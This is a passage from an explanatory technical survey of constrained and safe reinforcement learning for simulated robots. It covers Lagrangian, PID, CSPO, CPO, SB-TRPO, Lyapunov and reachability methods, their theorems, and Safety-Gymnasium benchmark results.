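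Their method is the augmented Lagrangian, an old technique from constrained optimisation that adds a squared penalty. For a policy near or above its budget, the objective becomes

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) − (β/2)(J_c(π) − d)²

where β sets the strength of the added term. The squared term breaks the tie that caused the trouble with the two routes. At λ = 200, the objective is now highest at p = 0.5 and nowhere else. With β = 40,000 and λ starting at zero, the best policies in successive rounds have p = 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The excess over the budget halves each time and the robot no longer jumps between the routes, though each of these policies is still slightly over budget.

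For tabular policies, the theorem's bound on the number of gradient evaluations is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so making the tolerance ε ten times smaller makes the bound a million times larger. The theorem assumes that every state has a nonzero chance of being the starting state, and that the updates use each policy's exact values rather than estimates from sampled episodes. Lu, Lin and colleagues extend the result to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. Their extension holds if the features can represent the required policies almost exactly.

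Neither version of the theorem covers neural networks. The team tried the method with neural networks on robot-control tasks and reports performance comparable to PPO-Lagrangian. In a small test environment with log-linear policies, PPO-Lagrangian did about as well as the new method, although it has no such theorem. The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't mean PPO-Lagrangian will fail, but users can rely only on its test results.

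### Controlling the multiplier

The ordinary update makes λ a running total of past excesses over the budget. Engineers who design thermostats and cruise controls know this as integral control, and they usually combine it with two other terms to prevent overshoot. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied the full combination, called PID control, to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past e) + K_D · (change in e))

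Here e is the current excess, J_c − d, and the designer chooses the three constants. The proportional term, K_P · e, shrinks as the policy approaches the budget, so the multiplier can start to fall before the policy gets there, which reduces the overshoot. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing. Ji and colleagues warn that if the constants are too large, the multiplier can itself oscillate or react to noise.

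Belouadah and colleagues' CSPO keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a temporary correction while the policy is over budget. It calculates the smallest change in the network's weights that would bring the cost back to the budget, assuming the cost changes linearly with the weights, and aims for a fraction α of that change. In the two-route problem, a robot that always takes the short route (p = 1) is 0.005 over budget, and its cost changes by 0.01 per unit of p. The smallest sufficient change in p is therefore 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. With α = 0.3, the target step is 0.15, which would lower p to 0.85. The step is smaller when the cost is more sensitive to the weights, which helps avoid overshoot.

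The correction disappears once the policy is within budget, so it does not change which policies satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Belouadah and colleagues also prove that, under smoothness assumptions, an idealised version of the algorithm converges to an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the weights bring almost no improvement and the cost exceeds the budget by at most ε. The policy at that point may not be the best one, or even a good one.

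### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium is a set of simulated tasks that Ji and colleagues built at Peking University as a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons, push a box or move in circles, and it incurs costs for entering hazards or hitting objects. In the velocity tasks, a simulated body earns reward for running forward and incurs costs for moving too fast. Ji and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, with PPO-Lagrangian on 40 navigation and six velocity tasks, using a cost budget of 25 per episode. The table gives average reward and cost per episode for six of these 46 tasks.

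| Task | PPO reward | PPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah velocity | 7,014 | 933.2 | 3,025 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid velocity | 9,118 | 959.8 | 6,587 | 19.0 |
| Swimmer velocity | 121 | 171.2 | 68 | 27.7 |
| Car, goal (level 1) | 32.6 | 58.9 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| Point, goal (level 1) | 26.3 | 48.2 | 12.5 | 37.6 |
| Ant, goal (level 2) | 86.1 | 165.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

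Across the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent. Safety improved greatly, and the agents still ran. Ji and colleagues state that all the safe algorithms met the budget on these tasks, but they report a cost of 27.7 for PPO-Lagrangian on Swimmer, which is over the budget.

The results are weaker on the navigation tasks, which have more randomness. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was over budget on 15 of the 40 tasks. On some of the others, it met the budget by doing almost nothing. In the harder Ant task, for example, the robot had no costs but earned only about 1 per cent of PPO's reward.

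Ji and colleagues found that the PID version was far over budget for less of its training time and met the budget on all six velocity tasks. But its final average cost was over budget on more than half of the navigation tasks.

The implementation also affects the result. On the easier Point goal task, Ji and colleagues measured an average cost of 37.6 for their own implementation of PPO-Lagrangian and about 19 for an older one, which also earned more reward. A claim that "PPO-Lagrangian meets the budget" on some task therefore applies to a particular implementation and its settings.

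### Averages, training runs and single episodes

Ji and colleagues tested policies from several random seeds, meaning training runs that differ only in their random numbers, but published only the averages. An average of 20, which is within the budget of 25, could come from one run at 5 and another at 35. Belouadah and colleagues give more detail for nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds for each method. Their figures below use the same budget and are averages over the last 100 rounds of training, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

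| Task | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost | CSPO reward | CSPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 ± 92 | 24.3 ± 1.7 | 3,232 ± 85 | 24.5 ± 0.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 ± 55 | 25.5 ± 0.7 | 6,497 ± 74 | 18.0 ± 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 ± 447 | 24.6 ± 3.6 | 2,008 ± 416 | 15.5 ± 4.1 |
| Hopper | 607 ± 475 | 22.6 ± 7.1 | 1,692 ± 70 | 7.1 ± 6.1 |
| Swimmer | 64 ± 20 | 30.5 ± 4.6 | 91 ± 56 | 4.8 ± 5.1 |
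| Car, button | 0.52 ± 0.40 | 25.8 ± 2.2 | 0.70 ± 0.32 | 23.4 ± 0.8 |
| Car, goal | 27.7 ± 1.7 | 26.8 ± 2.0 | 27.1 ± 0.9 | 24.0 ± 0.4 |
| Point, button | 9.1 ± 1.7 | 24.1 ± 4.7 | 10.2 ± 0.2 | 24.4 ± 0.3 |
| Point, goal | 21.8 ± 2.4 | 22.0 ± 1.6 | 23.8 ± 0.8 | 23.7 ± 0.4 |

PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was within the budget of 25 on five of the nine tasks, but its whole interval was below 25 only on the Point goal task. CSPO's whole interval was below 25 on every task, and it earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on eight. FOCOPS, a competing method, did better than CSPO on HalfCheetah, where it earned a reward of 2,871 with an average cost of 20.3. CSPO's designers used one α for velocity tasks and another for navigation tasks, so some of its advantage may come from tuning.

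These intervals describe the uncertainty in an interquartile mean, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. They do not show that every seed met the budget. A single bad training run could have little effect on this average, but a company that trains one network and puts it in a robot might get such a run.

Many policies during training were also over budget. On eight of the nine tasks, PPO-Lagrangian averaged between 83 and 214 rounds over budget per training run. CSPO had fewer such rounds on seven of the nine tasks and returned to the budget faster on all of them, but it still had more than 100 on five tasks.

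Neither benchmark study reports how often individual episodes went over budget. An average cost of 24 could mean that every episode costs 24, or that nine in ten cost nothing and the tenth costs 240. An expected cost of at most 25 guarantees that no more than a quarter of episodes cost 100 or more, and no more than a tenth cost 250 or more, but it gives no useful limit on how many exceed 25.

Ji and colleagues define a CMDP that limits discounted cost, but they report undiscounted cost per episode in their results. With their discount factor of 0.99, a violation 500 steps into an episode adds less than 1 per cent as much to the discounted cost as the same violation at the start.

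Robot benchmarks also make it easy to treat cost as something to trade against reward, which is harder to justify for many industrial requirements. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine environments from operations research, the study of planning and scheduling. An agent might decide which power stations to switch on, how to blend raw materials or how much stock to order. The team tested several existing safe reinforcement learning algorithms and found some tasks manageable, while others exposed what they call fundamental limitations.

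In one chemical-plant scheduling task, the cost is the sum of penalties for stock outside its limits, unavailable equipment and other broken constraints. If the agent orders a batch larger than the stock allows, the simulator reduces the batch to a feasible size and adds the difference to the cost. A policy can therefore stay within a cost budget and still order impossible batches, because the simulator corrects them. A real plant would need its own component to correct such orders.

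## Constrained Policy Optimization and its theorem

A Lagrangian method raises its multiplier only after the policy has gone over budget. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proposed CPO, an algorithm that predicts the cost of new policies before each update and considers only those whose predicted cost is within the budget. They also proved a limit on how far the true cost can exceed the budget after an update.

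### One update

CPO extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. It needs such a limit because its data come from the current policy and are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. TRPO measures the change in each state s by the KL divergence

D(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) log( π(a | s) / π_k(a | s) )

where π_k is the current policy and π is the new one. The divergence is zero if both policies choose in the same way, and grows as they move apart. With two actions to choose from, raising the probability of one from 50 to 57 per cent gives a divergence of about 0.01. The trust region contains every policy whose average divergence, over the states the current policy visits, is at most δ. (Here δ is the size of a step, not a failure probability.)

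Each update then looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

maximise E[A_r(s, a)]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average D(s) ≤ δ

A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages under the current policy. The averages are over states from the current policy's episodes and actions from the new policy. The second line adds the predicted change in cost to the current cost and compares the sum with the budget. Dividing by 1 − γ turns a per-step average into a discounted total.

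Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, for instance after a bad update. CPO then takes a recovery step that lowers the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows, without regard to reward.

Suppose the two-route robot starts by taking the short route on 20 per cent of trips, the budget is 0.005 and δ = 0.01. The trust region lets CPO raise this share to 26 per cent, then to 32, 39 and 46. It would allow about 53 per cent at the next update, but the cost limit stops the increase at 50, which is the best policy within the budget. Every earlier policy is also within the budget, whereas the Lagrangian method kept jumping between the routes. CPO also uses a multiplier, but it calculates a new one for every update instead of adjusting the old one.

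### The bound on cost

The predicted cost is exact for the two-route robot because each trip involves only one decision. In longer tasks a new policy also changes which states the agent visits. If a robot starts turning left more often, it will spend more time in the corridor on the left, but CPO's prediction weights that corridor by how often the old policy went there. Achiam and colleagues proved that this error is limited:

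J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The left side is the new policy's true expected discounted cost. On the right, d is the budget, δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. In a given state, this advantage is how much the expected cost changes if the new policy chooses the first action and the current policy chooses the rest, instead of the current policy choosing them all.

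The theorem applies to any class of policies, including neural networks, and to every update whose predicted cost is within the limit. Excess cost does not build up over training, because the bound starts from the limit and not from the previous policy's cost.

The difficulty is the size of the added term. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound is then true of every possible policy, including one that has an accident at every step. A smaller ε reduces the term in proportion:

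| ε | Added term |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 1.4 |

With a budget of 25, the bound falls below 100 only if ε is less than about 0.054. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and budgets between 0.1 and 10 in their experiments. This value of γ raises the added term to about 5,600 times ε.

A small trust region tends to make ε smaller. If the policy changes equally in every state, a divergence of 0.01 can move at most about 7 percentage points of probability between actions. If the expected costs of the best and worst actions differ by at most 1 in every state, ε is then at most 0.07 and the added term is at most 99. If the difference is at most 0.1, the added term is at most 9.9, which could be useful.

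But the trust region limits only the average change across states, while ε depends on the worst state. Suppose one state accounts for a thousandth of the current policy's visits. The divergence there can be almost 10, so an action the policy used to choose once in 20,000 times can become certain. If that action adds 1 to the expected cost, ε is about 1. Calculating ε would require the exact cost advantages in every state, which nobody has for a large environment, so users of CPO do not normally know their own bound.

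Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update, which adds the possible error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the budget. With this update, if the starting policy is within the budget, every later policy stays within it and the return never falls. They did not use this update because its steps would be too small. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a policy 5 below its budget could change by a divergence of only about 0.00000013, nearly 80,000 times less than 0.01, even if its predicted cost stayed the same. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which develops a later method of the same type, replaces the theoretical coefficients with a trust region for the same reason.

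The 2017 paper's introduction nevertheless claims that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, while its abstract claims only "near-constraint satisfaction". *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) more accurately describes CPO as bounding the size of the worst violation at each update.

### What the implementation approximates

Even the weaker bound assumes the algorithm solves the update problem exactly. Doing so takes too much computation for a network with thousands of weights, so the implementation solves a simpler problem, and each simplification drops a condition the theorem requires.

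| What the implementation uses | What the theorem needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A linear approximation of the predicted cost | A predicted cost of at most d | The cost curves upwards and ends up above d |
| A quadratic approximation of the divergence | An average divergence of at most δ | The policy leaves the trust region, so the √(2δ) in the bound is too small |
| Averages over a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 steps | The exact current cost and exact averages over states | A batch with unusually few accidents makes the policy look safer than it is |
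| Advantages estimated with a learned value network (a critic) | The true cost advantages | The predicted change in cost has the wrong size or even the wrong sign |

CPO checks for some of these errors. After calculating a step, it measures the new policy's predicted cost and divergence on the batch, and shortens the step until both are within their limits. This corrects for errors from the linear and quadratic approximations, at least for the states in the batch. The check cannot detect a misleading batch or a faulty critic, because it relies on both.

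Achiam and colleagues found that errors in the estimated advantages mattered in practice. They calculated these estimates from observed costs and the critic's predictions, and one setting controlled the balance between the two. For the more complex robots, relying only on observed costs made the algorithm greatly overestimate the cost gradient and take unsafe steps. They found a better value for the setting by trying several.

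The theorem does not cover the recovery step, because its bound applies to updates that meet the predicted cost limit, and CPO uses recovery when no such update exists. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that recovery will bring CPO back within the budget, or limit how many steps that takes.

In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost of each step to leave some margin for error. They trained a small network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and added a multiple of this probability to the cost. A poor predictor can make the margin too small or too large, but the increased cost is never below the true cost because the added term is never negative.

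### CPO in experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks with simulated robots, from a simple moving point to a humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In the other, it had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO's cost settled close to the limit in every environment and almost exactly at it in the simpler ones.

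"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares its method with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region. The Lagrangian method usually finished training within the cost budget but exceeded it along the way. On the circle task with a four-legged robot, for example, its cost rose sharply after about 350 rounds, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its weight. On the same task, a weight of 1 led to huge costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

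Later comparisons have been less favourable. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested CPO and several other methods on a wider range of robots and tasks, with a target cost of zero. The methods had lower costs than TRPO, which ignores cost, but neither CPO nor the Lagrangian methods reliably eliminated violations. CPO earned about as much reward as TRPO but struggled to learn safe behaviour on the more complex robots. The Lagrangian methods tended to be safer but to earn less reward. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) attributes CPO's weaker results to approximation errors and also criticises how much computation CPO needs.

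### SB-TRPO and a budget of zero

A designer who wants no accidents can set the budget to zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that CPO then spends too much time in recovery, and they give a small example in which it never learns the task.

In their example, an agent can earn reward only by entering a second state, where it has a safe action and an unsafe one. The best policy always enters and always takes the safe action. Suppose the initial policy enters on 20 per cent of runs and then takes the unsafe action half the time. Its cost is above zero, so CPO takes a recovery step, which can make the agent enter less often or choose the unsafe action less often. A recovery step never makes the agent enter more often, because that would raise the cost and use up part of the trust region. The probability of the unsafe action shrinks but does not reach zero, so CPO stays in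 recovery for ever. The agent therefore never enters on more than 20 per cent of runs or earns more than a fifth of the best reward.

The proof depends on the formula for the divergence. Wagner and colleagues swap π and π_k in the formula that Achiam and colleagues used, so no update can reduce a probability to exactly zero. With the original formula, an update could do this, and CPO could then start to optimize reward. The example is still relevant to neural networks because they usually give every action some probability. Such a policy never has a cost of exactly zero in this example, so CPO remains in recovery.

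SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) asks for only part of the possible reduction in cost at each update, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. Let c* be the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region can achieve. The new policy must satisfy

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β(J_c(π_k) − c*)

where β, the safety bias, is a number above 0 and at most 1. If the current cost is 10 and one update could reduce it to 6, then β = 0.75 requires the new cost to be 7 or less. Among the policies in the trust region that meet this requirement, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest return. Some policy always meets it, so there is no separate recovery step. With β = 1, the method behaves like CPO with a zero budget.

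Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a finite decision problem, repeating this update makes the cost converge to the lowest achievable level, which is zero if some policy has no violations. If β is below 1, the return also converges to the best return among policies with that lowest cost. This result is stronger than CPO's bound in one respect, because it guarantees convergence to these values from any starting point. But it assumes exact knowledge of every policy's cost and return, and it gives no rate of convergence. Every policy in the sequence may still have some probability of an accident.

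The version for neural networks needs the same kinds of approximation as CPO, plus one more. It calculates two steps, one that raises reward as much as possible and one that lowers cost as much as possible, and takes a weighted average. If the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 4, then β = 0.75 requires a reduction of 0.75 × 4 = 3. Weighting the reward step by 0.2 and the cost step by 0.8 achieves this, since 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3.

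The theorem for this version is only local. If the cost gradient is not zero, a small enough step in the mixed direction lowers the cost. A small enough step also does not reduce the return if β is below 1, the reward gradient is not zero and the cost-reducing step does not itself work against reward. Wagner and colleagues assume exact gradients, and their theorem does not show that repeated steps lead to zero cost.

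When a policy is nearly safe, a batch may contain no violations. The estimated cost gradient is then zero, and the algorithm takes a step based only on reward, which may lead back towards unsafe behaviour. In one of the circle tasks, some policies that had almost eliminated cost became unsafe again for a while. Wagner and colleagues explain that the update does not account for how close a policy is to being unsafe.

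### Results with a zero budget

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using the hardest version (level 2) of the five navigation tasks. They trained five seeds of each method for 20 million steps and set the cost limit of all ten competing methods to zero. SB-TRPO used β = 0.75 throughout. Each cell in the table gives the safe reward and then the safety probability. The safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero, and the safety probability is the percentage of episodes without a violation.

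| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 7.5 / 99% | 0.96 / 99% | 7.5 / 86% | 11 / 81% | 7.1 / 75% |
| Point, push | 0.33 / 79% | −1.2 / 77% | −0.29 / 59% | −0.49 / 78% | 0.12 / 67% |
| Car, push | 0.38 / 71% | −1.3 / 93% | −0.13 / 65% | −0.19 / 89% | −0.01 / 47% |
| Point, goal | 1.6 / 68% | −1.3 / 86% | 1.3 / 47% | 0.09 / 79% | 0.95 / 15% |
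| Car, goal | 1.4 / 66% | −0.73 / 82% | 1.2 / 45% | 0.23 / 75% | 0.93 / 15% |
| Hopper velocity | 860 / 100% | 880 / 100% | 510 / 58% | 72 / 60% | 1,000 / 72% |
| Swimmer velocity | 48 / 98% | −3.8 / 99% | 18 / 57% | 1.3 / 33% | 34 / 90% |

SB-TRPO has the highest safe reward of these five methods on five of the seven tasks, and it combines reward with safety more consistently than the others. But on Swimmer, another method, P3O, earned more than twice SB-TRPO's average reward (110 against 49) at a lower average cost (0.22 against 0.87). The results also vary a lot between seeds. For example, the safe reward of 48 on Swimmer has a standard deviation of 26.

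CPO was clearly safer than SB-TRPO on three of the navigation tasks, but its average reward there was negative, which can happen when a robot moves away from its goal. SB-TRPO made some progress on those tasks, at some loss of safety. Zhao and colleagues found almost the reverse for CPO, which kept its reward and lost safety, although both teams set the target cost to zero. The robots, tasks and implementations differed, so neither result describes CPO in general. CPO's updates in these experiments also took less than a tenth as long as PPO-Lagrangian's, despite the criticism of CPO's speed from Hazra and colleagues.

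The update directions support the explanation that CPO was stuck in recovery. On the car circle task, CPO's updates were mostly at 90 degrees or more to the direction that would raise reward fastest, so they improved reward little or not at all, while SB-TRPO's were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees. In videos of the same task, CPO's car moved back and forth near the centre of the circle instead of driving around it.

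None of the methods came close to eliminating violations on the harder tasks. With SB-TRPO, 32 per cent of episodes on the Point goal task contained at least one violation. The average cost on that task was 18, which would satisfy the usual Safety-Gymnasium budget of 25. Since about two thirds of the episodes had zero cost, the others must have averaged around 56. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to noisy gradients and to a cost signal that appears only when the robot touches a hazard. They recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

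A given value of the safety bias, β, does not correspond to a particular level of safety. When Wagner and colleagues kept β at 0.75 but estimated advantages with a critic instead of from observed returns alone, the safe reward on the Point goal task rose from 1.6 to 5.0, and the proportion of safe episodes fell from 68 to 51 per cent. Raising β to 0.8 returned both figures to about their earlier values.

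### The case against positive cost thresholds

Most research in this area uses a positive budget, such as 25 in Safety-Gymnasium. Wagner and colleagues object that this confuses the amount of harm a designer would accept with a setting that makes training work. If a violation means that a car has hit someone, no positive number is acceptable. They say researchers need to allow some violations to get learning started, and that the necessary amount depends on the task, the algorithm and the network. It is about 17 for the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 for Point push, and well below 1 for the velocity and circle tasks.

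With a budget of zero, Lagrangian methods can never lower the multiplier, even if it has become too large. They lower it only when cost is below the budget, and cost cannot be negative.

To see what a positive budget does, Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the competing methods with a limit of 15. These are the results for CPO, with the safe reward followed by the percentage of safe episodes:

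| Task | Limit 0 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 0.96 / 99% | 8.3 / 54% |
| Point, push | −1.2 / 77% | 0.24 / 61% |
| Point, goal | −1.3 / 86% | 0.29 / 69% |
| Swimmer velocity | −3.8 / 99% | 0.001 / 0.1% |

On Swimmer, almost every episode now contained a violation, although the expected cost could still have been within the limit. This is strong evidence that a budget that suits one task can be far too generous for another. Wagner and colleagues also say that the higher limit did not substantially improve reward on the easier tasks, but their figures for CPO on the circle task contradict this. CPO's safe reward there rose more than eightfold, to slightly above SB-TRPO's 7.5, even with nearly half of the episodes counted as zero.

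A well-chosen budget can also come close to SB-TRPO's results. On the Point goal task, RCPO, a Lagrangian method, had a safe reward of 1.0 and completed 71 per cent of episodes safely with a budget of 15. SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.6 and completed 68 per cent safely. The difference in safety is well within the variation between seeds. Finding such a budget takes trial and error for each task, whereas SB-TRPO used the same β for every task.

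The objection applies to costs that represent catastrophic failures. Wagner and colleagues accept positive budgets for costs such as wear or battery use, since a robot may use its battery as long as it finishes the job before the battery runs out.

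## Value functions that estimate future danger

A cost budget limits the expected cost of a whole episode, but the agent has to choose one action at a time. To judge a single action, it needs an estimate of what that action will lead to. An ordinary value function estimates future reward, and a safety critic does the same for danger. It is a learned function that takes a state and an action and returns the expected future cost or the probability of failure, so the agent can avoid actions with high predictions. (CPO also uses a cost critic, but only to calculate its updates.)

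### The probability of failure

Let f(s) be the probability that an agent starting in state s ever reaches an unsafe state under its current policy. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that f satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

f(s) = max{ 1[s is unsafe], E[f(s′)] }

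The bracket equals 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. In an unsafe state f is therefore 1, and in any other state it is the average of f over the possible next states s′.

Suppose a robot is driving fast along a warehouse aisle. Each second, it stays in the aisle with probability 0.9, reaches its dock and stops with probability 0.09, or hits a shelf with probability 0.01. Since f is 0 at the dock and 1 at the shelf,

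f(aisle) = 0.9 f(aisle) + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1

and f(aisle) = 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. The robot collides on one trip in ten, although the risk in any second is only one in a hundred, because it spends ten seconds in the aisle on average. If it drives slowly, the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.0495 and 0.0005, and f(aisle) falls to 0.01.

The simplest way to use a critic is to block every action whose predicted failure probability is above a threshold, but this can fail even if the critic is perfect. Suppose the critic has learned the values for slow driving and the threshold is 5 per cent. One second of fast driving followed by slow driving has a failure probability of 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the rule allows fast driving. A second later, the same calculation allows it again. The robot therefore drives fast all the way and collides on 10 per cent of trips, twice the threshold, because each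 prediction was calculated for a robot that slows down after one second.

### From one budget to a limit in every state

In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity, such as energy, that decreases as a system runs. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses one to track how much cost the agent may still incur.

Their method starts from a baseline policy π_B whose expected cost is within the budget d. It then needs a function L that gives every state a non-negative number. L must be zero at the end of an episode and at most d in the starting state s₀. In every other state, it must satisfy

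L(s) ≥ E[c(s, a) + L(s′)]

when the baseline chooses the action a. Any new policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state is also within the budget. To see why, apply the inequality in the starting state and then in each state that follows:

L(s₀) ≥ E[c₀ + L(s₁)] ≥ E[c₀ + c₁ + L(s₂)] ≥ …

L is zero at the end of the episode, so the total expected cost is at most L(s₀), which is at most d.

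The inequality for a state involves only the probabilities of the actions in that state and is linear in them. The algorithm can therefore improve the policy by solving a small linear programme for each state, instead of handling one constraint on whole episodes.

Chow and colleagues build L from the baseline's expected future cost plus a small allowance ε for every remaining step. If the allowance is the same everywhere, the largest possible value is

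ε = (d − J_c(π_B)) / (expected number of steps under π_B)

Suppose the two-route robot's baseline policy always takes the long route. The baseline's expected cost is zero and each trip has one decision, so a budget of 0.005 gives an allowance of 0.005. The short route adds 0.01 to the expected cost, so the robot may take it with probability at most 0.5. Taking it with probability 0.5 is the best policy within the budget, and the method finds that policy in one update.

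On longer tasks, the algorithm can take many updates to reach a policy that the budget already allows. Suppose an episode lasts 30 steps, the baseline has an expected cost of 2 and the budget is 5. The allowance is (5 − 2) / 30 = 0.1 per step. At one step, the robot could choose a more rewarding action that adds 2 to the expected cost and changes nothing else. Choosing it every time would bring the total to 4, which is within the budget, but the per-step allowance permits it with a probability of only 0.05. The algorithm then makes the new policy its baseline and recalculates the allowance. It takes 33 updates before the robot may choose the action every time.

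### What the Lyapunov theorems prove

For a problem with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, Chow and colleagues prove that if the starting policy is within the budget, every later policy is too, and the return never falls. This guarantee is stronger than CPO's theorem, which allows some excess over the budget.

The theorem doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. For that, Chow and colleagues need the baseline to be close enough to an optimal policy already, and they acknowledge that this is hard to check because it requires estimating the distance to a policy that is still unknown.

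The method can also limit the probability of failure. The designer adds a marker to the state that records whether the agent has failed and assigns a cost of 1 to the first failure only, so the expected cost equals the failure probability.

For larger problems, Chow and colleagues replace the exact calculations with neural networks. One critic estimates the baseline's future cost and another the number of steps left, and the algorithm combines these estimates to approximate L. It then solves the linear programme for a batch of states and trains a policy network to imitate the solutions. The proof requires the inequality to hold in every state, with the true L and exact action probabilities, but the algorithm enforces it only in the sampled states, using an estimated L, and the network copies the probabilities imperfectly. Chow and colleagues expect safety during training to carry over if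 the approximation errors are low, but the algorithm does not check that they are.

They tested both versions on a 25-by-25 grid, where a robot had to reach a destination and incurred a cost of 1 for each step on an obstacle. When the probabilities were known, the safe version of policy iteration stayed within the budget and earned a good return at every obstacle density they tried, from 0 to 50 per cent. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but exceeded the budget on grids with many obstacles.

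The neural versions started from a random policy, so the theorem's starting condition did not hold either. Even so, once a run found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe. This is encouraging, but a 625-square grid is an easy test for a critic.

### Lyapunov methods on harder tasks

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, tried the approach on 12 Safety Gym tasks with simulated robots and a cost limit of 25. Their own method, LBPO, adds a penalty to the objective:

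−β log( ε − [Q_c(s, π(s)) − Q_c(s, π_B(s))] )

Q_c is the cost critic for the baseline, so the term in square brackets is the extra cost of the new policy's action. As that extra cost approaches the allowance ε, the penalty grows without limit. A larger β makes the penalty significant at a smaller extra cost, so the agent is more cautious.

"Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization" compares LBPO with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, SDDPG and a crude method called Backtrack. SDDPG is a 2019 version of the Lyapunov method for continuous actions, which the researchers had to reimplement. Backtrack maximises reward while the policy is within the limit and minimises cost while it is over. Each cell below gives the percentage of policies during training that were over the limit, followed by the final return as a percentage of ordinary PPO's.

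| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SDDPG | Backtrack | LBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal (level 1) | 48 / 83 | 79 / 45 | 78 / 45 | 85 / 67 | 4 / 48 |
| Point, goal (level 2) | 60 / 20 | 75 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 94 / 4.5 | 34 / 2.6 |
| Point, push (level 2) | 51 / 48 | 66 / 21 | 36 / 22 | 77 / 41 | 0 / 36 |
| Car, goal (level 2) | 61 / 6.6 | 57 / 17 | 68 / 22 | 84 / 16 | 0 / 21 |
| Doggo, goal (level 1) | 90 / 0 | 0 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.2 | 7 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.7 |

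LBPO kept at least 96 per cent of its policies within the limit on 11 of the 12 tasks. Four of those tasks used Doggo, a four-legged robot. No safe method earned more than 8 per cent of PPO's return on the Doggo tasks, so a lack of violations there means little.

The exception is the harder Point goal task, PointGoal2, where a third of LBPO's policies exceeded the limit and the final one received almost no reward. Sikchi and colleagues attribute this to the task, because even an agent trained only to reduce cost did not find a safe policy. If no safe policy exists, no Lyapunov method can have the safe baseline it needs. When the baseline exceeds the limit, the allowance ε is negative and LBPO's logarithm is undefined at the current policy. But two thirds of LBPO's policies measured as safe on this task, so safe policies may exist but be hard to find or keep.

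Sikchi and colleagues also conclude that CPO and SDDPG are safe mostly because of the recovery steps they take after exceeding the limit, since Backtrack, which uses only recovery steps, does about as well. The results only partly support this, because Backtrack was over the limit more than twice as often as SDDPG on the harder Point push task.

### Reachability and RESPO

Reachability analysis identifies the states from which an agent can avoid violations forever. In a system without randomness, a reachability value function gives the worst violation on the path from each state, so a value of zero means the path has no violations.

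This value is a poor training signal because it ignores everything except the worst moment. A robot that hits a wall hard once has the same value as one that hits it just as hard and then scrapes along it for a minute. It also does not extend directly to random environments, where one state can lead to many different paths. RESPO, the method of Ganai and colleagues, therefore uses expected cost to measure the damage and the failure probability to decide how much weight reward should have. In each state it maximises

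(1 − p)(V_r − λV_c) − pV_c

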